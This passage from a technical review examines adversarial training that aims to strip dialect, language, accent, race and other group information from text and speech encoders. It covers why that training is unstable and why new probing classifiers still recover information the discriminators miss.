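| Canada | 7,113 | 94.0% | 35.2% |
| India | 4,821 | 88.1% | 22.3% |

For US requests, the discriminator raised accuracy from 88.2% to 97.5% on services that work differently in each country, such as restaurant booking, but lowered it from 81.9% to zero on services that work the same way everywhere. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model had stopped using the shared encoder and relied on the country-specific ones, but they could not explain why British requests were unaffected.

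The collapse may also have come from their formula, which adds the reversed cross-entropy loss without a λ to limit its weight. This loss has no minimum, so it can outweigh the task loss. If the program followed the formula literally, it also trained the discriminator to be wrong, the same problem as in ROMPAR's formula. Nobody tested the shared encoder for leakage, so we can't conclude from the collapse that removal was too strong.

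### Dialects

Classifiers for abusive language often flag harmless tweets in African American English. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) tried to reduce these false positives. An existing model inferred the dialect labels from the words in each tweet, much as in Elazar and Goldberg's data. Xia and colleagues first trained the encoder and classifier normally, then alternated between training a two-layer discriminator to predict dialect and training the encoder with the uniform-target loss.

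On a dataset of 100,000 tweets, the false-positive rate for offensive language in the dialect fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, while overall accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.3%. On a second dataset of 25,000 tweets, the false-positive rate rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. Xia and colleagues point out that annotators had labelled 97% of the dialect tweets in this test set as toxic. That left only 49 harmless ones, so the increase is about two tweets. But the same classifier also produced slightly more false positives on a separate collection of 20,000 tweets in the dialect, which the small number of harmless tweets in the test set can't explain.

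The discriminator's accuracy fell by only 2 to 10 points during training. After several more rounds, the classifier's accuracy dropped sharply, and Xia and colleagues concluded that they could not remove the dialect completely without damaging the task. They did not train a new attacker, but one would probably have recovered at least as much dialect information as the discriminator did.

The data in *MuDRiC* (Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues, 2025) should have suited the method better. The task was to decide whether an Arabic sentence makes sense, such as "No one wants to live with rats" or "Georgia Tech trains dragons". GPT-4o translated every sentence into Egyptian, Gulf, Levantine and Moroccan Arabic, so the dialects were equally common and unrelated to the correct answer. The researchers fine-tuned two Arabic encoders with a dialect discriminator behind a gradient-reversal layer. Adding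 the discriminator changed the accuracy of MARBERT, which was pre-trained on many dialects, from 80.07% to 79.97%, and Moroccan remained the weakest dialect. AraBERT, pre-trained mostly on Modern Standard Arabic, stayed at chance. Elozeiri and colleagues suggest that MARBERT's representations were already robust to dialect, but they did not measure leakage.

Held, Ziems and Yang (2023), in *TADA*, trained adapters, small added layers that change a model's internal vectors while its original weights stay fixed. A rule-based program rewrote 1,000 Standard American English sentences in each of four other varieties of English. The adapters then learned to make each rewritten sentence's vectors resemble those of the original. One loss measured the distance between the two classification tokens' vectors. The other came from a discriminator, a small transformer that read all the tokens' vectors.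 (The printed formulas have both the discriminator and the adapters raising the dialect's score, so one of the signs must be wrong.)

Average scores on seven language tasks were:

| Variety of English | Without the adapters | With the adapters |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 74.7 | 77.5 |
| Indian | 74.4 | 74.7 |
| Nigerian | 76.3 | 76.7 |
| Singaporean | 70.9 | 74.8 |

The discriminator contributed little to these gains. Removing it lowered the score for African American English by only 0.3 points, to 77.2. With the discriminator alone, training became unstable and the score fell to 32.6. Most of the improvement for African American and Singaporean English came from a single task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical. On the other six tasks, the average gain for African American English was under one point. Held and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could still identify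 the dialect.

### Language identity in multilingual BERT

Languages are easier to identify than dialects, and masked-word training rewards an encoder for keeping languages separate, since a missing word in a French sentence is almost always French. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020), in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, tried to remove language information during pre-training. They continued masked-word training of multilingual BERT on sentences in 73 languages and added linear discriminators behind gradient-reversal layers. Each of the encoder's twelve layers had two discriminators, apparently one for the classification token's vector and one for the average of the other tokens' vectors.

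They then trained a linear attacker to identify the language, and reported its accuracy at the layer where it did best. They also measured how often a sentence's vector was closer to its translation than to any other sentence in the other language. For comparison, they tried centring, which subtracts a language's average vector from each of its sentence vectors.

| Measure | Original | Original, centred | Adversarial | Adversarial, centred |
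|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language accuracy, classification token | 93.5% | 86.7% | 79.6% | 33.7% |
| Language accuracy, average vector | 96.0% | 85.3% | 95.1% | 85.5% |
| Translations found, classification token | 63.9% | 68.4% | 54.9% | 68.6% |
| Translations found, average vector | 77.6% | 83.8% | 75.5% | 82.8% |

Random guessing would identify the language 1.4% of the time, so the discriminators left most of the language information in place, especially in the average vector. In the study of hospital notes, the discriminators received only the classification token's vector. If Libovický's discriminators also received the average, then giving discriminators the right vector isn't enough to remove the information. Centring the original vectors worked better on every measure except the attacker's accuracy on the classification token. But centring requires knowing each text's language, which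 is easy to identify for French and Hindi but harder for dialects.

Adversarial training also made translations harder to find. Tanti, van der Plas and colleagues (2021), in *On the Language-specificity of Multilingual BERT and the Impact of Fine-tuning*, distinguish language neutrality from language confusion, which helps explain this. An encoder is language-neutral if it gives translations nearly the same vector, and it achieves language confusion if its vectors don't reveal the language. A discriminator trains the encoder for confusion, which does not guarantee neutrality. Suppose an encoder gives positive English reviews the value 1 and negative ones −1, and does the reverse for French. If each language has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, no attacker can identify the language from these values, but a sentiment classifier trained on English will be wrong about every French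 review.

Tanti and colleagues used 33 languages and applied the discriminator while fine-tuning multilingual BERT on English examples. In one experiment, they tested in 15 languages whether the model could decide if one sentence implies or contradicts another. They then trained a new single-layer attacker to identify the language. The last column gives the V-measure, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely automatically formed clusters of the vectors match the languages.

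| Training | Task F1 | Language F1, task texts | Language F1, Wikipedia | V-measure, task texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 29.7 | 49.8 | 97.0 | 35.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.3 | 39.2 | 97.2 | 6.8 |
| Gradient reversal | 62.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 18.8 |
| Pushing the discriminator towards equal probabilities | 62.1 | 3.4 | 54.3 | 20.0 |

Gradient reversal reduced the attacker's score on Wikipedia from 97.2 to 1.5, the strongest removal result in any of these studies, although task performance fell by four points. But the clusters matched the languages more closely than after ordinary fine-tuning, which should not happen if the language information had been removed. The attacker's score is also suspiciously low. Random guessing among 33 equally common languages gives an F1 of about 3, and always naming the same language gives about 0.2. The attacker may have failed to learn, perhaps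 because the researchers chose its settings for the main task, not for language identification.

Their part-of-speech experiment raises a similar doubt. Ordinary fine-tuning, without a discriminator, seemed to reduce the language score from 78.3 to 0.3, but the attacker's learning rate was a hundred times higher after fine-tuning than before. Gradient reversal lowered the language score to 0.1 and the task score from 59.6 to 53.5.

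UniBERT, by Avram and colleagues, is a rare recent example of adversarial pre-training for text encoders. The models learned to predict masked words and to imitate multilingual BERT, while a discriminator predicted the language from the average of the token vectors. Fine-tuning on all languages together, instead of one at a time, improved their scores by an average of 7.7%, compared with 1.2% for other multilingual models. Avram and colleagues attribute much of this gain to the discriminator, but they did not train a version without it. The UniBERT models are also smaller than the others and may simply benefit more from extra fine-tuning data.

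It is unclear whether the discriminator worked as intended. The paper describes flipping the sign of the discriminator's loss before optimisation, which would cause the same problem as in Lee's formula if the flip applied to all the weights. The paper does not report results from an attacker, which would have settled the question.

### Accents

*AIPNet* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2019) compares discriminators used in pre-training and in fine-tuning more carefully, using 3,800 hours of English speech in nine accents, including those of the US, India, Korea and Vietnam. Pre-training needed accent labels but no transcripts. One encoder learned to keep the accent and another to hide it from a discriminator, while a decoder reconstructed the sound from both outputs. The accent-hiding encoder then became the first part of a speech recogniser.

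The table gives average word error rates, roughly the share of words the recogniser gets wrong. In the second row, a recogniser trained on US speech produced the transcripts for the other accents.

| Human transcripts available for | Four baselines | Discriminator in pre-training only | Discriminator in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accents | 8.6–8.8% | 8.4% | 10.1% |
| US speech only | 25.0–26.2% | 25.7% | 24.6% |

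In relative terms, the best version in each comparison made 2.3% to 4.5% fewer errors than the baselines when all accents had transcripts, and 1.6% to 6.1% fewer when only US speech did. In the first case, that is at most 0.4 fewer errors per hundred words. Keeping the discriminator during fine-tuning helped when the transcripts were poor and hurt when they were good. Chen and colleagues suggest that it prevents overfitting to bad transcripts but hinders training when there is plenty of good data. Not every accent benefited. With human transcripts for US speech only, the best system's error rate on US speech was 11.8%, compared with roughly 9.5% for the baselines.

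Chen and colleagues offer as evidence of removal a two-dimensional plot in which the accents form clusters before adversarial training and mix afterwards. Such plots can be misleading. In Tanti's experiment, the Wikipedia vectors barely clustered by language after ordinary fine-tuning, but the linear attacker still scored 97.2.

Speech researchers continue to use the method. *LASE* (2026) applies gradient reversal to voice vectors so that they identify a speaker without revealing which of four languages the person is speaking. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* notes that ordinary gradient reversal treats every moment of a recording alike, although cues to the speaker's group may be concentrated in a few moments. Some newer methods therefore learn where to apply the discriminator's gradient.

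### How much dialect still affects language models

The problem persists in larger models. Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave language models 1,200 problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning, each in both Standard American and African American English. With step-by-step reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 91.1% of the Standard American versions and 88.0% of the African American English versions. Across eight models, the gap ranged from 1.5 to 5.7 points. In a separate test on nine smaller open models, African American English reduced accuracy by 3.1 points, while translating the problems or adding random spelling errors reduced it by at most 1.2 points.

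The difference is already present after pre-training. Elle found that the loss per token was about 0.56 higher on the African American English versions. The gradients from the two versions of a problem were also less similar on average (0.35) than those from two unrelated problems in Standard English (0.57). Deleting 15% of the characters had about the same effect as changing the dialect.

Dialect is also very easy to recover. A linear attacker identified it from the internal vectors of nine models with at least 99% accuracy, against 50% by chance. Accuracy stayed above 86% when Elle made the models read the text one character at a time, so tokenization is not the main source of the leakage. An encoder may leak dialect even if it treats two dialects as similar in meaning. Google's EmbeddingGemma gave tweets in African American English and their standard rewrites an average similarity of 0.92,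 compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts, but an attacker needs only a small, consistent difference.

Elle did not try to remove dialect information, and the experiments do not show that it causes the gap in accuracy.

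## Why is training against a discriminator unstable?

In ordinary training, all the weights move to lower the same loss, and a small enough step will normally lower it. With a discriminator, every update to one network changes the problem the other is solving. The two networks can then circle a solution without reaching it, or spiral away from it, even in a game with only two weights.

### The smallest game

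Let the encoder have one weight, *e*, and the discriminator one weight, *d*, and let them compete over the quantity

f(*e*, *d*) = *e* × *d*

The encoder changes *e* to lower f, and the discriminator changes *d* to raise it. The gradient for *e* is *d*, and the gradient for *d* is *e*, so a step of size 0.1 gives

new *e* = *e* − 0.1 × *d*
new *d* = *d* + 0.1 × *e*

The only solution is *e* = *d* = 0, where both gradients are zero. Suppose training starts at (1, 0), a distance of 1 from the solution. The first step leads to (1, 0.1) and the second to (0.99, 0.2), which is 1.01 away. In general, the squared distance after a step is

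(*e* − 0.1*d*)² + (*d* + 0.1*e*)² = 1.01 × (*e*² + *d*²)

Every step therefore multiplies the weights' distance from the solution by √1.01, or about 1.005, wherever they start. The weights circle the solution once every 63 steps and end each lap 37% further away. After 1,000 steps, they are 145 times as far away as at the start.

Finite step size causes the outward drift. With infinitely small steps, the weights would follow a circle. A finite step moves them in a straight line tangent to that circle, so they land outside it.

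*Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games* (Rosca, Wu and colleagues, 2021) shows that when both networks update simultaneously in finite steps, they behave as if they were training continuously on slightly different losses. Each modified loss includes a term that favors making the other network's gradient larger. In the smallest game, the discriminator's gradient is *e*, so the extra term pushes the encoder to make *e* larger, and likewise pushes the discriminator to make *d* larger. Alternating updates remove the spiral in this game because the encoder responds to the discriminator's new weight instead of its old one, but the weights still circle the solution without approaching it.

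### A limit on the learning rate

Most objectives also pull the weights inward to some extent, and training converges if this pull is stronger than the drift. Acuna and colleagues worked out when this happens for their three-player game of encoder, task head and discriminator. They define a solution as a local Nash equilibrium, where no network can lower its own loss by slightly changing only its own weights.

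Their analysis uses the Jacobian, a table of how each weight's gradient changes when any weight changes. In ordinary training this table is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real numbers. Gradient reversal makes it asymmetric, as the rates of +0.072 and −0.072 in the earlier one-weight example showed, so its eigenvalues can be complex. The updates move against the gradients, which flips the sign of each eigenvalue. The resulting eigenvalue *a* + *ib* describes one pattern of movement near the solution, where *a* is negative when the weights move toward the solution and *b* is the speed at which they rotate around it.

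With a learning rate of η, one step multiplies the distance from the solution by

√((1 + η*a*)² + (η*b*)²)

This is less than 1 only if η is below −2*a* / (*a*² + *b*²). Acuna and colleagues approximate the steps by a continuous path and get nearly the same limit when rotation is much faster than the inward pull:

η < −2*a* / (*b*² − *a*²)

In the smallest game, *a* is zero, so no learning rate works. With *a* = −3 and no rotation (*b* = 0), any learning rate below 0.67 works. Rotation lowers this limit sharply because *b* is squared.

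The paper's own example has *a* = −3 and *b*² = 9,796. The formula gives 6/9,787, or about 0.0006, but the paper prints 0.0062, ten times too much. At a learning rate of 0.006, which the printed limit allows, the distance would grow by 15% per step. (The matrix in the main text also has a sign error. The second number in its first row should be −2, as it is in the appendix, and only that version has the eigenvalues the paper gives.)

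The proof assumes that a local Nash equilibrium exists, that training starts near it, and that every step uses all the data. Acuna and colleagues also infer from measurements on GANs that *b* is large, but they don't measure it for an encoder with a gradient-reversal layer. The result explains why adversarial training may need unusually small steps, but a developer can't use it to calculate a safe learning rate for BERT.

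### Runge-Kutta steps

Acuna and colleagues propose following the continuous path more closely. They use a second-order Runge-Kutta optimiser, which takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, then returns to the start and moves along the average of the old and new gradients. In the smallest game, the trial step from (1, 0) leads to (1, 0.1) and the real one to (0.995, 0.1). The real step increases the distance from the origin by about 0.001%, compared with 0.5% for the trial step alone.

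According to their analysis, this removes the upper limit on the learning rate, but only because the analysis ignores smaller errors. In their example, the exact limit is about 0.0067, still eleven times the limit for ordinary steps.

They tested the optimiser on three kinds of data. In the digit experiment, the classifier was trained on one set of handwritten digits and tested on another. In VisDA, it was trained on computer renderings of objects and tested on photographs. The third experiment used the Amazon reviews from Ganin's experiments. DANN is the common name for Ganin's method, and f-DAL is a later method with a different discriminator loss.

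| Experiment | Usual optimiser | Second-order Runge-Kutta |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, DANN | 93.2% | 95.3% |
| VisDA, DANN | 71.7% | 73.8% |
| VisDA, f-DAL | 72.9% after 29,500 steps | 76.4% after 10,500 steps |
| Amazon reviews, DANN | 76.3% | 78.1% |

A Runge-Kutta step took 0.49 seconds on average, compared with 0.26 for an ordinary step, because it computes the gradients twice. If those timings apply to the f-DAL experiment, training took about 1.4 hours instead of 2.1. Two other optimisers designed for games scored lower on the digits. Consensus optimisation reached 93.8%, and the extra-gradient method, which diverged at learning rates above 0.006, reached 86.7%.

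The text result is the weakest of the four. A fourth-order version raised it slightly, to 78.5%, but the encoder was a small two-layer network. The 76.3% came from an earlier paper by other researchers, who used a learning rate one-tenth as high, so some of the gain may reflect differences between the two programs.

None of these experiments used a transformer. Developers usually train transformers with a version of Adam, which Acuna and colleagues found to be the least stable of the standard optimisers on the digits. Adam diverged at learning rates above 0.001. That is a hundred times the rate commonly used to fine-tune BERT, so the finding doesn't show that Adam is unstable at the lower rate.

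### Signs of trouble during training

The discriminator's accuracy is the number developers watch most closely, but it is hard to interpret. Accuracy near chance can mean that the encoder has removed the group information or that the discriminator has not learned anything. An average near chance can also hide an oscillation. If the two groups keep swapping sides of the decision boundary, as in the earlier example with flipped labels, the discriminator may be right about 98% of the texts in some batches and 2% in others, with an average of 50%. Plotting the accuracy for every batch would reveal this. Accuracy far below chance is a particularly clear warning, since it also counts as leakage.

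A discriminator's loss can rise and then level off either because the encoder has removed the group information or because the discriminator can't keep up with the changing encoder. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), the loss followed this pattern with adversarial training but fell sharply without it. The paper interprets the pattern as successful removal, but the loss curve alone doesn't rule out the other explanation.

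Karouzos, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2021), in *UDALM*, describe most of the usual symptoms in a transformer. They used the Amazon reviews to adapt BERT from one type of product to another. First they continued its masked-word training on unlabelled reviews of the new type. Then they fine-tuned it on labelled reviews of the old type, with or without a discriminator for product type. The figures are averages over twelve pairs of product types, with five runs for each pair:

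| Training | Accuracy | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 89.9% | 0.7 |
| Masked-word training, then fine-tuning | 90.8% | 0.7 |
| Masked-word training, then fine-tuning with a discriminator | 87.7% | 1.5 |

Karouzos and colleagues found that the discriminator lowered accuracy by three points and doubled the variation between runs. For classifiers trained on DVD reviews and tested on book reviews, the standard deviation rose from 0.8 to 3.1. The team also had to choose a new λ whenever they changed the amount of unlabelled data. Their alternative, which keeps the masked-word loss during fine-tuning, needed little tuning and reached 91.7% accuracy.

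They also saw the groups swap sides, with the encoder making reviews of each product type look like the other, so the two types remained easy to separate. They attribute this to their objective, which subtracts the discriminator's loss and minimises the result. If their program also minimised that result over the discriminator's weights, it had the same sign problem as ROMPAR's formula. With a correct gradient-reversal layer, the swap could instead start an oscillation.

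*On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) found that ordinary fine-tuning, without a discriminator, can also give very different results with different random seeds, and attributed this to vanishing gradients. To measure how much instability a discriminator adds, a developer therefore needs several runs with it and several without it.

### When the encoder collapses

An encoder that gives every text the same vector hides the group perfectly but is useless. Training can approach this solution, and the discriminator's accuracy will look the same as it does when removal succeeds.

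In *Collapse, Not Invariance*, Lysikova, Borodin and colleagues (2026) looked for such collapses in detectors of fake speech. Their main detector, AASIST3, starts from a speech encoder pre-trained on unlabelled recordings. The discriminator had to tell clean recordings from altered ones, such as those with added noise. They trained the detector with a gradient-reversal layer and, separately, with alternating updates. In both cases they raised λ from 0 to 1 and used three random seeds.

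To detect a collapse, they measured the average distance between the representations of different recordings. With alternating updates, it was 5.8 and 5.4 for two seeds and 0.04 for the third, which had collapsed. In the collapsed run, the distance between a clean recording and its altered version was 0.02, compared with about 3 in the other two. The collapsed run would have looked the most successful by this second distance alone. None of the runs with a gradient-reversal layer collapsed.

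The discriminator may not have caused the collapse. Three of the four collapses among the 24 AASIST3 runs happened with the same seed, and one of those runs had no discriminator or other added loss on the representation. Results from a second detector, DF-Arena, point more towards the discriminator. Three of its six adversarial runs collapsed, including both runs that updated the whole network. But Lysikova and colleagues trained each version only once and did not examine the encoders from the other DF-Arena runs in the same way.

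Even without a collapse, AASIST3's average error rate was higher with a discriminator (40.6% with a gradient-reversal layer and 42.5% with alternating updates) than without one (34.9%). Both adversarial versions did worse than ordinary training on every seed.

Developers of text encoders could run the same check with little extra computation by recording the average distance between the vectors of different texts throughout training. A large fall suggests a collapse, although an encoder can also shrink all its vectors without losing information. Training a new classifier for the main task can distinguish the two cases, since it would still work if the vectors had only shrunk.

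### What the remedies change

The smallest game shows how some of the remedies affect the spiral. All rows start at a distance of 1 from the solution. The second row uses twice as many steps because each step is half as long.

| Updates | Final distance from the solution |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous, 1,000 steps of size 0.1 | 145 |
| Simultaneous, 2,000 steps of size 0.05 | 12 |
| Alternating, 1,000 steps of size 0.1 | between 0.98 and 1.03 |
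| Second-order Runge-Kutta, 1,000 steps of size 0.1 | 1.01 |
| Simultaneous with gradient penalties, 1,000 steps of size 0.1 | 0.007 |

**Raising λ gradually** keeps the encoder's adversarial updates weak at first. With λ at 0.1, the spiral in the smallest game grows by 0.05% per step instead of 0.5%. A small λ protects the encoder while the discriminator is untrained, but the protection ends as λ rises. Ganin's schedule is still in use, for example in *Investigation of generalization to unseen audio generation models* (2026), but it did not prevent the collapse in Lysikova's experiment. Karouzos and colleagues got better results from a constant λ of 0.01 than from a rising one.

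**More discriminator steps** help if the discriminator has a best response to the current encoder. Suppose the quantity in the smallest game is *e* × *d* − *d*²/2. The discriminator's best weight is then *d* = *e* for any *e*. If it reaches that weight before every encoder step, the encoder's gradient is *e*, so with a step size of 0.1 each step shrinks *e* by 10% and the rotation disappears. The original game has no best *d*, so extra steps would only make *d* grow. In Rosca's image experiments, extra steps helped or hurt depending on the learning rates. Easley and Farquhar's better results with a classifier trained to convergence are consistent with the case where extra steps help, but a very accurate discriminator can also leave the encoder with almost no gradient.

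**Separate learning rates** are a less compute-intensive way to help the discriminator keep up. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) sets the discriminator's rate at five times the encoder's. With simultaneous updates, this can make the rotation worse. In the smallest game, the growth depends on the product of the two rates, so raising the discriminator's from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the growth from 0.5% to 2.5% per step. When Rosca and colleagues trained GANs on small photographs with alternating updates, they got the best results when the discriminator's rate was more than half the generator's. The same ratios gave no advantage with simultaneous updates. A ratio copied from GAN research may therefore bring no benefit in a program that uses a gradient-reversal layer and updates both networks simultaneously, as Talukdar and colleagues do with RoBERTa and its discriminator.

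**Gradient penalties** counteract the drift. Each network's loss gains a term for the squared size of the other network's gradient, which cancels the unwanted reward for making that gradient larger. In the smallest game, this adds a multiple of *e*² to the encoder's loss and of *d*² to the discriminator's, which pulls both weights towards zero. Rosca and colleagues prove that a similar two-weight game converges if the multiple is more than a quarter of the learning rate. That threshold would be 0.025 here, and the table uses a multiple of 0.05.

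On the photographs, penalties that cancelled the drift let plain gradient descent with simultaneous updates match Adam's best result, although it needed more steps and its results varied more between seeds. With alternating updates, cancelling both networks' drift terms could make training worse. The penalties also require gradients of gradients, which would take a lot of computation for a large text encoder.

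The benefit of these changes also depends on the loss. When Rosca and colleagues trained the generator with flipped labels, alternating updates were hardly better than simultaneous ones. A developer who already uses flipped labels instead of reversed cross-entropy may therefore gain little from changing the update order.

**Smoothing the discriminator's labels** limits its confidence. If the target probability for the true group is 0.9 instead of 1, the discriminator's loss is lowest at a score of 2.2, and increasing its weights to push the score higher would raise the loss. *Free Lunch for Domain Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that the encoder's gradients oscillated strongly in ordinary adversarial training on an image dataset and became smoother with this change.

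### Stopping at the right step

If training never settles, the last step may not produce the best encoder. In a study of hospital notes, Liu and colleagues found traces of patients' recorded race in a Llama model's vectors and tried to remove them. They kept the model's original weights fixed and trained small added matrices to improve its summaries, while a linear discriminator behind a gradient-reversal layer was trained to predict race from the last token's vector. After training, they tested whether a new linear attacker and a new neural network could predict race from that vector. Chance accuracy was 20%. They measured summary quality with ROUGE-L, which scores overlap with a human-written summary from 0 to 100.

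| λ | Training steps | Summary quality | Linear attacker | Neural attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 14.9 | 23.0% | 21.9% |
| 0.02 | 1,200 | 14.5 | 20.3% | 20.6% |
| 0.02 | 2,000 | 14.3 | 22.7% | 22.8% |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 7.2 | 22.8% | 22.5% |

With λ at 0.02, leakage was close to zero after 1,200 steps, but most of it had returned by step 2,000. Raising λ to 0.5 halved the quality of the summaries and left leakage about the same as without a discriminator. Liu and colleagues suggest that later training on the summaries may have reorganised the vectors and made race recoverable again.

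The differences are small, however, and each accuracy has a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the rebound could partly be noise. This vector also had little leakage to remove.

Liu and colleagues chose the version from step 1,200 by a rule they had fixed in advance. They trained a linear attacker on each saved version, kept the versions whose leakage on validation data was at most 2.5 points, and took the one with the best summaries. Such a rule can find a good version even when the final one is worse, but it doesn't make training more stable. It requires saving the model regularly and training a new attacker on every saved version.

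## Why can a new classifier find the group when the discriminator cannot?

A discriminator at chance shows only that one classifier, at one moment in training, could not predict the group. Elazar and Goldberg trained encoders on tweets until the discriminator performed at chance, then froze the encoders and trained new classifiers, with the same architecture as the discriminator, to predict the group from the representations. Every new classifier beat chance. Researchers have since found the same gap between discriminators and new classifiers in images and tables, but a follow-up study that Elazar co-wrote suggests that part of the leakage was specific to the original tweets.

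### The experiment on tweets

The encoder was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a tweet one word at a time. Its final state, a list of 300 numbers, served as Z. The task head, the discriminator and the attacker were each a small network with one hidden layer. A gradient-reversal layer with λ = 1 connected the discriminator to the encoder.

Neither task should require any knowledge of the writer. For the sentiment task, the researchers collected tweets with happy or sad emoji, deleted the emoji, and trained the network to predict which kind had been there. For the mention task, they deleted usernames and trained it to predict whether the tweet had contained one. The dialect data had 166,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for testing. For gender and age, they used about 170,000 tweets from a collection of tweets by 436 people, whom annotators had looked up on LinkedIn.

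In every experiment, the discriminator's accuracy dropped early and then stayed around 50%. For race in the sentiment task, it was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data, but an attacker trained on the same encoder reached 56.0%.

| Task and group | Attacker, no removal | Attacker, with discriminator | Leakage removed | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 59% | 67.4% → 64.7% |
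| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 39% | 81.2% → 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 16% | 77.5% → 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 22% | 74.7% → 72.5% |

(The paper lists the gap between attacker and discriminator for race and sentiment as 5.0 points, although 56.0 and 49.0 are seven apart. The figure fits if both are distances from 50%.)

The discriminator therefore removed some group information, most of it for race and very little for gender. The test also made the attacker's task harder, because the attacker was trained on the same tweets as the encoder. When Elazar and Goldberg used 166,000 tweets that were not part of the adversarial training, the attacker's accuracy for race in the sentiment task rose to 59.7%.

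Overfitting alone does not explain why an attacker can find the group, because the encoder fails to hide it even in the training tweets, which the encoder and discriminator processed dozens of times. Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the other 10%. Accuracy was 62.2% for race in the sentiment task, 64.3% for race in the mention task, 58.1% for gender and 59.7% for age. If the encoder had learned to hide the group in its training tweets but not in others, the attackers would have been at chance.

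### Larger discriminators, other values of λ and several discriminators

The obvious remedy is a stronger discriminator. The researchers increased its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000 while keeping the attacker's hidden layer at 300. They also varied λ and trained two to ten discriminators at once from different random starting weights, hoping that each would rely on different clues. The table gives the attacker's accuracy for the best setting of each kind.

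| Setting | Race (sentiment) | Gender (mention) | Age (mention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 64.5% | 60.1% | 59.4% |
| One discriminator, 300 units, λ = 1 | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| Best larger discriminator | 56.2% (5,000 units) | 55.4% (8,000 units) | 54.3% (500 units) |
| Best other λ | 56.8% (0.5) | 54.9% (1.5) | 53.2% (5) |
| Best set of discriminators | 54.8% (five) | 54.1% (five) | 55.7% (five) |

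No setting worked best for all three groups, and none brought the attacker down to chance. For age, enlarging the discriminator to 5,000 units left the attacker at 60.2% accuracy, slightly higher than with no discriminator. Setting λ to 5 gave the best result for age, but it lowered accuracy on the mention task from 74.7% to 69.0% and made the sentiment task untrainable. With five discriminators, task accuracy stayed at chance for the first five passes through the data, and with ten it never rose above chance.

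These best results also look slightly better than they are. A test on 10,000 tweets has a margin of error of about one percentage point, so the lowest of a dozen figures will usually be lower than a repeat run with the same setting would give.

Elazar and Goldberg also tried resetting the discriminator's weights at intervals, training it before letting its gradients reach the encoder, adding hidden layers, and using dropout, which switches off random units during training. None of these did better, and neither did combinations of the more successful methods.

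They then repeated the race experiment on data in which one dialect supplied 80% of the tweets with one sentiment and 20% of those with the other. They trained and tested the attacker on balanced tweets, so it could not simply infer the dialect from the sentiment. Without removal, the attacker's accuracy was 73.5%, compared with 64.5% in the earlier experiment on balanced data. One ordinary discriminator reduced it to 60.6%. Every larger discriminator and every other usable λ did worse, leaving it at 62.0% to 69.4%. Five discriminators reduced it to 58.6%, but two left it at 70.8%.

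### Where the information remained

To locate the leakage, the researchers combined parts of two encoders. Attackers reached 64.5% on the encoder trained without a discriminator and 54.8% on the one trained against five discriminators. They reached 67.8% when the recurrent layer came from the unprotected encoder and the word vectors from the protected one, and 59.3% with the opposite combination. The recurrent layer therefore seems to matter more than the word vectors. However, the combined parts had never trained together, which may be why the first combination leaked more than the fully unprotected encoder.

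Rare words may account for some of the rest. A word's vector changes only when the word occurs in a training text, so adversarial training has few chances to remove group information from a rare one. Elazar and Goldberg trained ten attackers and found that words were significantly rarer in tweets that at least nine attackers labelled the same way than in tweets on which the attackers split evenly. The rare words included "Bestfrand" and "Naw", though some of the consistently labelled tweets showed the dialect through grammar, as in "Going over Bae house".

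This is only a correlation. An unusual spelling like "Bestfrand" is both rare and a strong clue to dialect, so it would help an attacker however often it appeared in training. Encoders like BERT also split rare words into common pieces whose vectors get many updates. That should weaken the effect, but it doesn't remove dialect from the text, since Elle's attackers still identified dialect when language models processed the text one character at a time.

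### When the discriminator is too simple

A discriminator can fail because no setting of its weights would let it detect the group. Suppose Z is a single number, normally distributed with mean 0 in both regions, and its standard deviation is 1 for northern texts and 3 for southern ones. Large positive and large negative values both suggest the South, but a linear discriminator's score is a straight-line function of Z, so it can't be higher at both ends than in the middle. Cross-entropy training therefore sets the slope to zero, and the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every text.

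An attacker that uses the absolute value of Z does much better. The two distributions are equally dense at about ±1.57. If the attacker labels texts between those limits as northern and the rest as southern, it is correct for 88% of northern texts and 60% of southern ones, or 74% overall. An employer who accepted applicants within the same limits would accept 88% of northerners and 40% of southerners, even though the discriminator performed at chance.

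(A one-sided rule that labels values above 1.57 as southern would reach 62%, so linear classifiers are not all helpless here. But cross-entropy training doesn't find that rule, because its many errors on negative southern values cost too much.)

*LEACE* (2023) proves that if every group has the same average vector, no linear classifier can achieve a lower cross-entropy loss than one that ignores Z. Cross-entropy is convex in the score, so a classifier's average loss within a group is at least the loss it would have if every text in the group had the group's average vector. If those averages are equal, the classifier would give them all the same score, so it can do no better than one that ignores Z. The same holds for any other convex loss. A linear discriminator can therefore push an encoder towards equal averages, but it provides no gradient for removing differences in spread or shape.

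These differences can hold nearly all the information. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) used the closed-form method from *LEACE* to equalise the average face-recognition vectors of women and men. A linear attacker's accuracy for gender fell from 65.1% to 48.0%, but that of a neural network with four hidden layers barely changed, from 95.8% to 96.0%. Judged by the linear attacker alone, the removal would have looked complete. Text vectors may behave differently, but a developer can only find out by training a nonlinear attacker.

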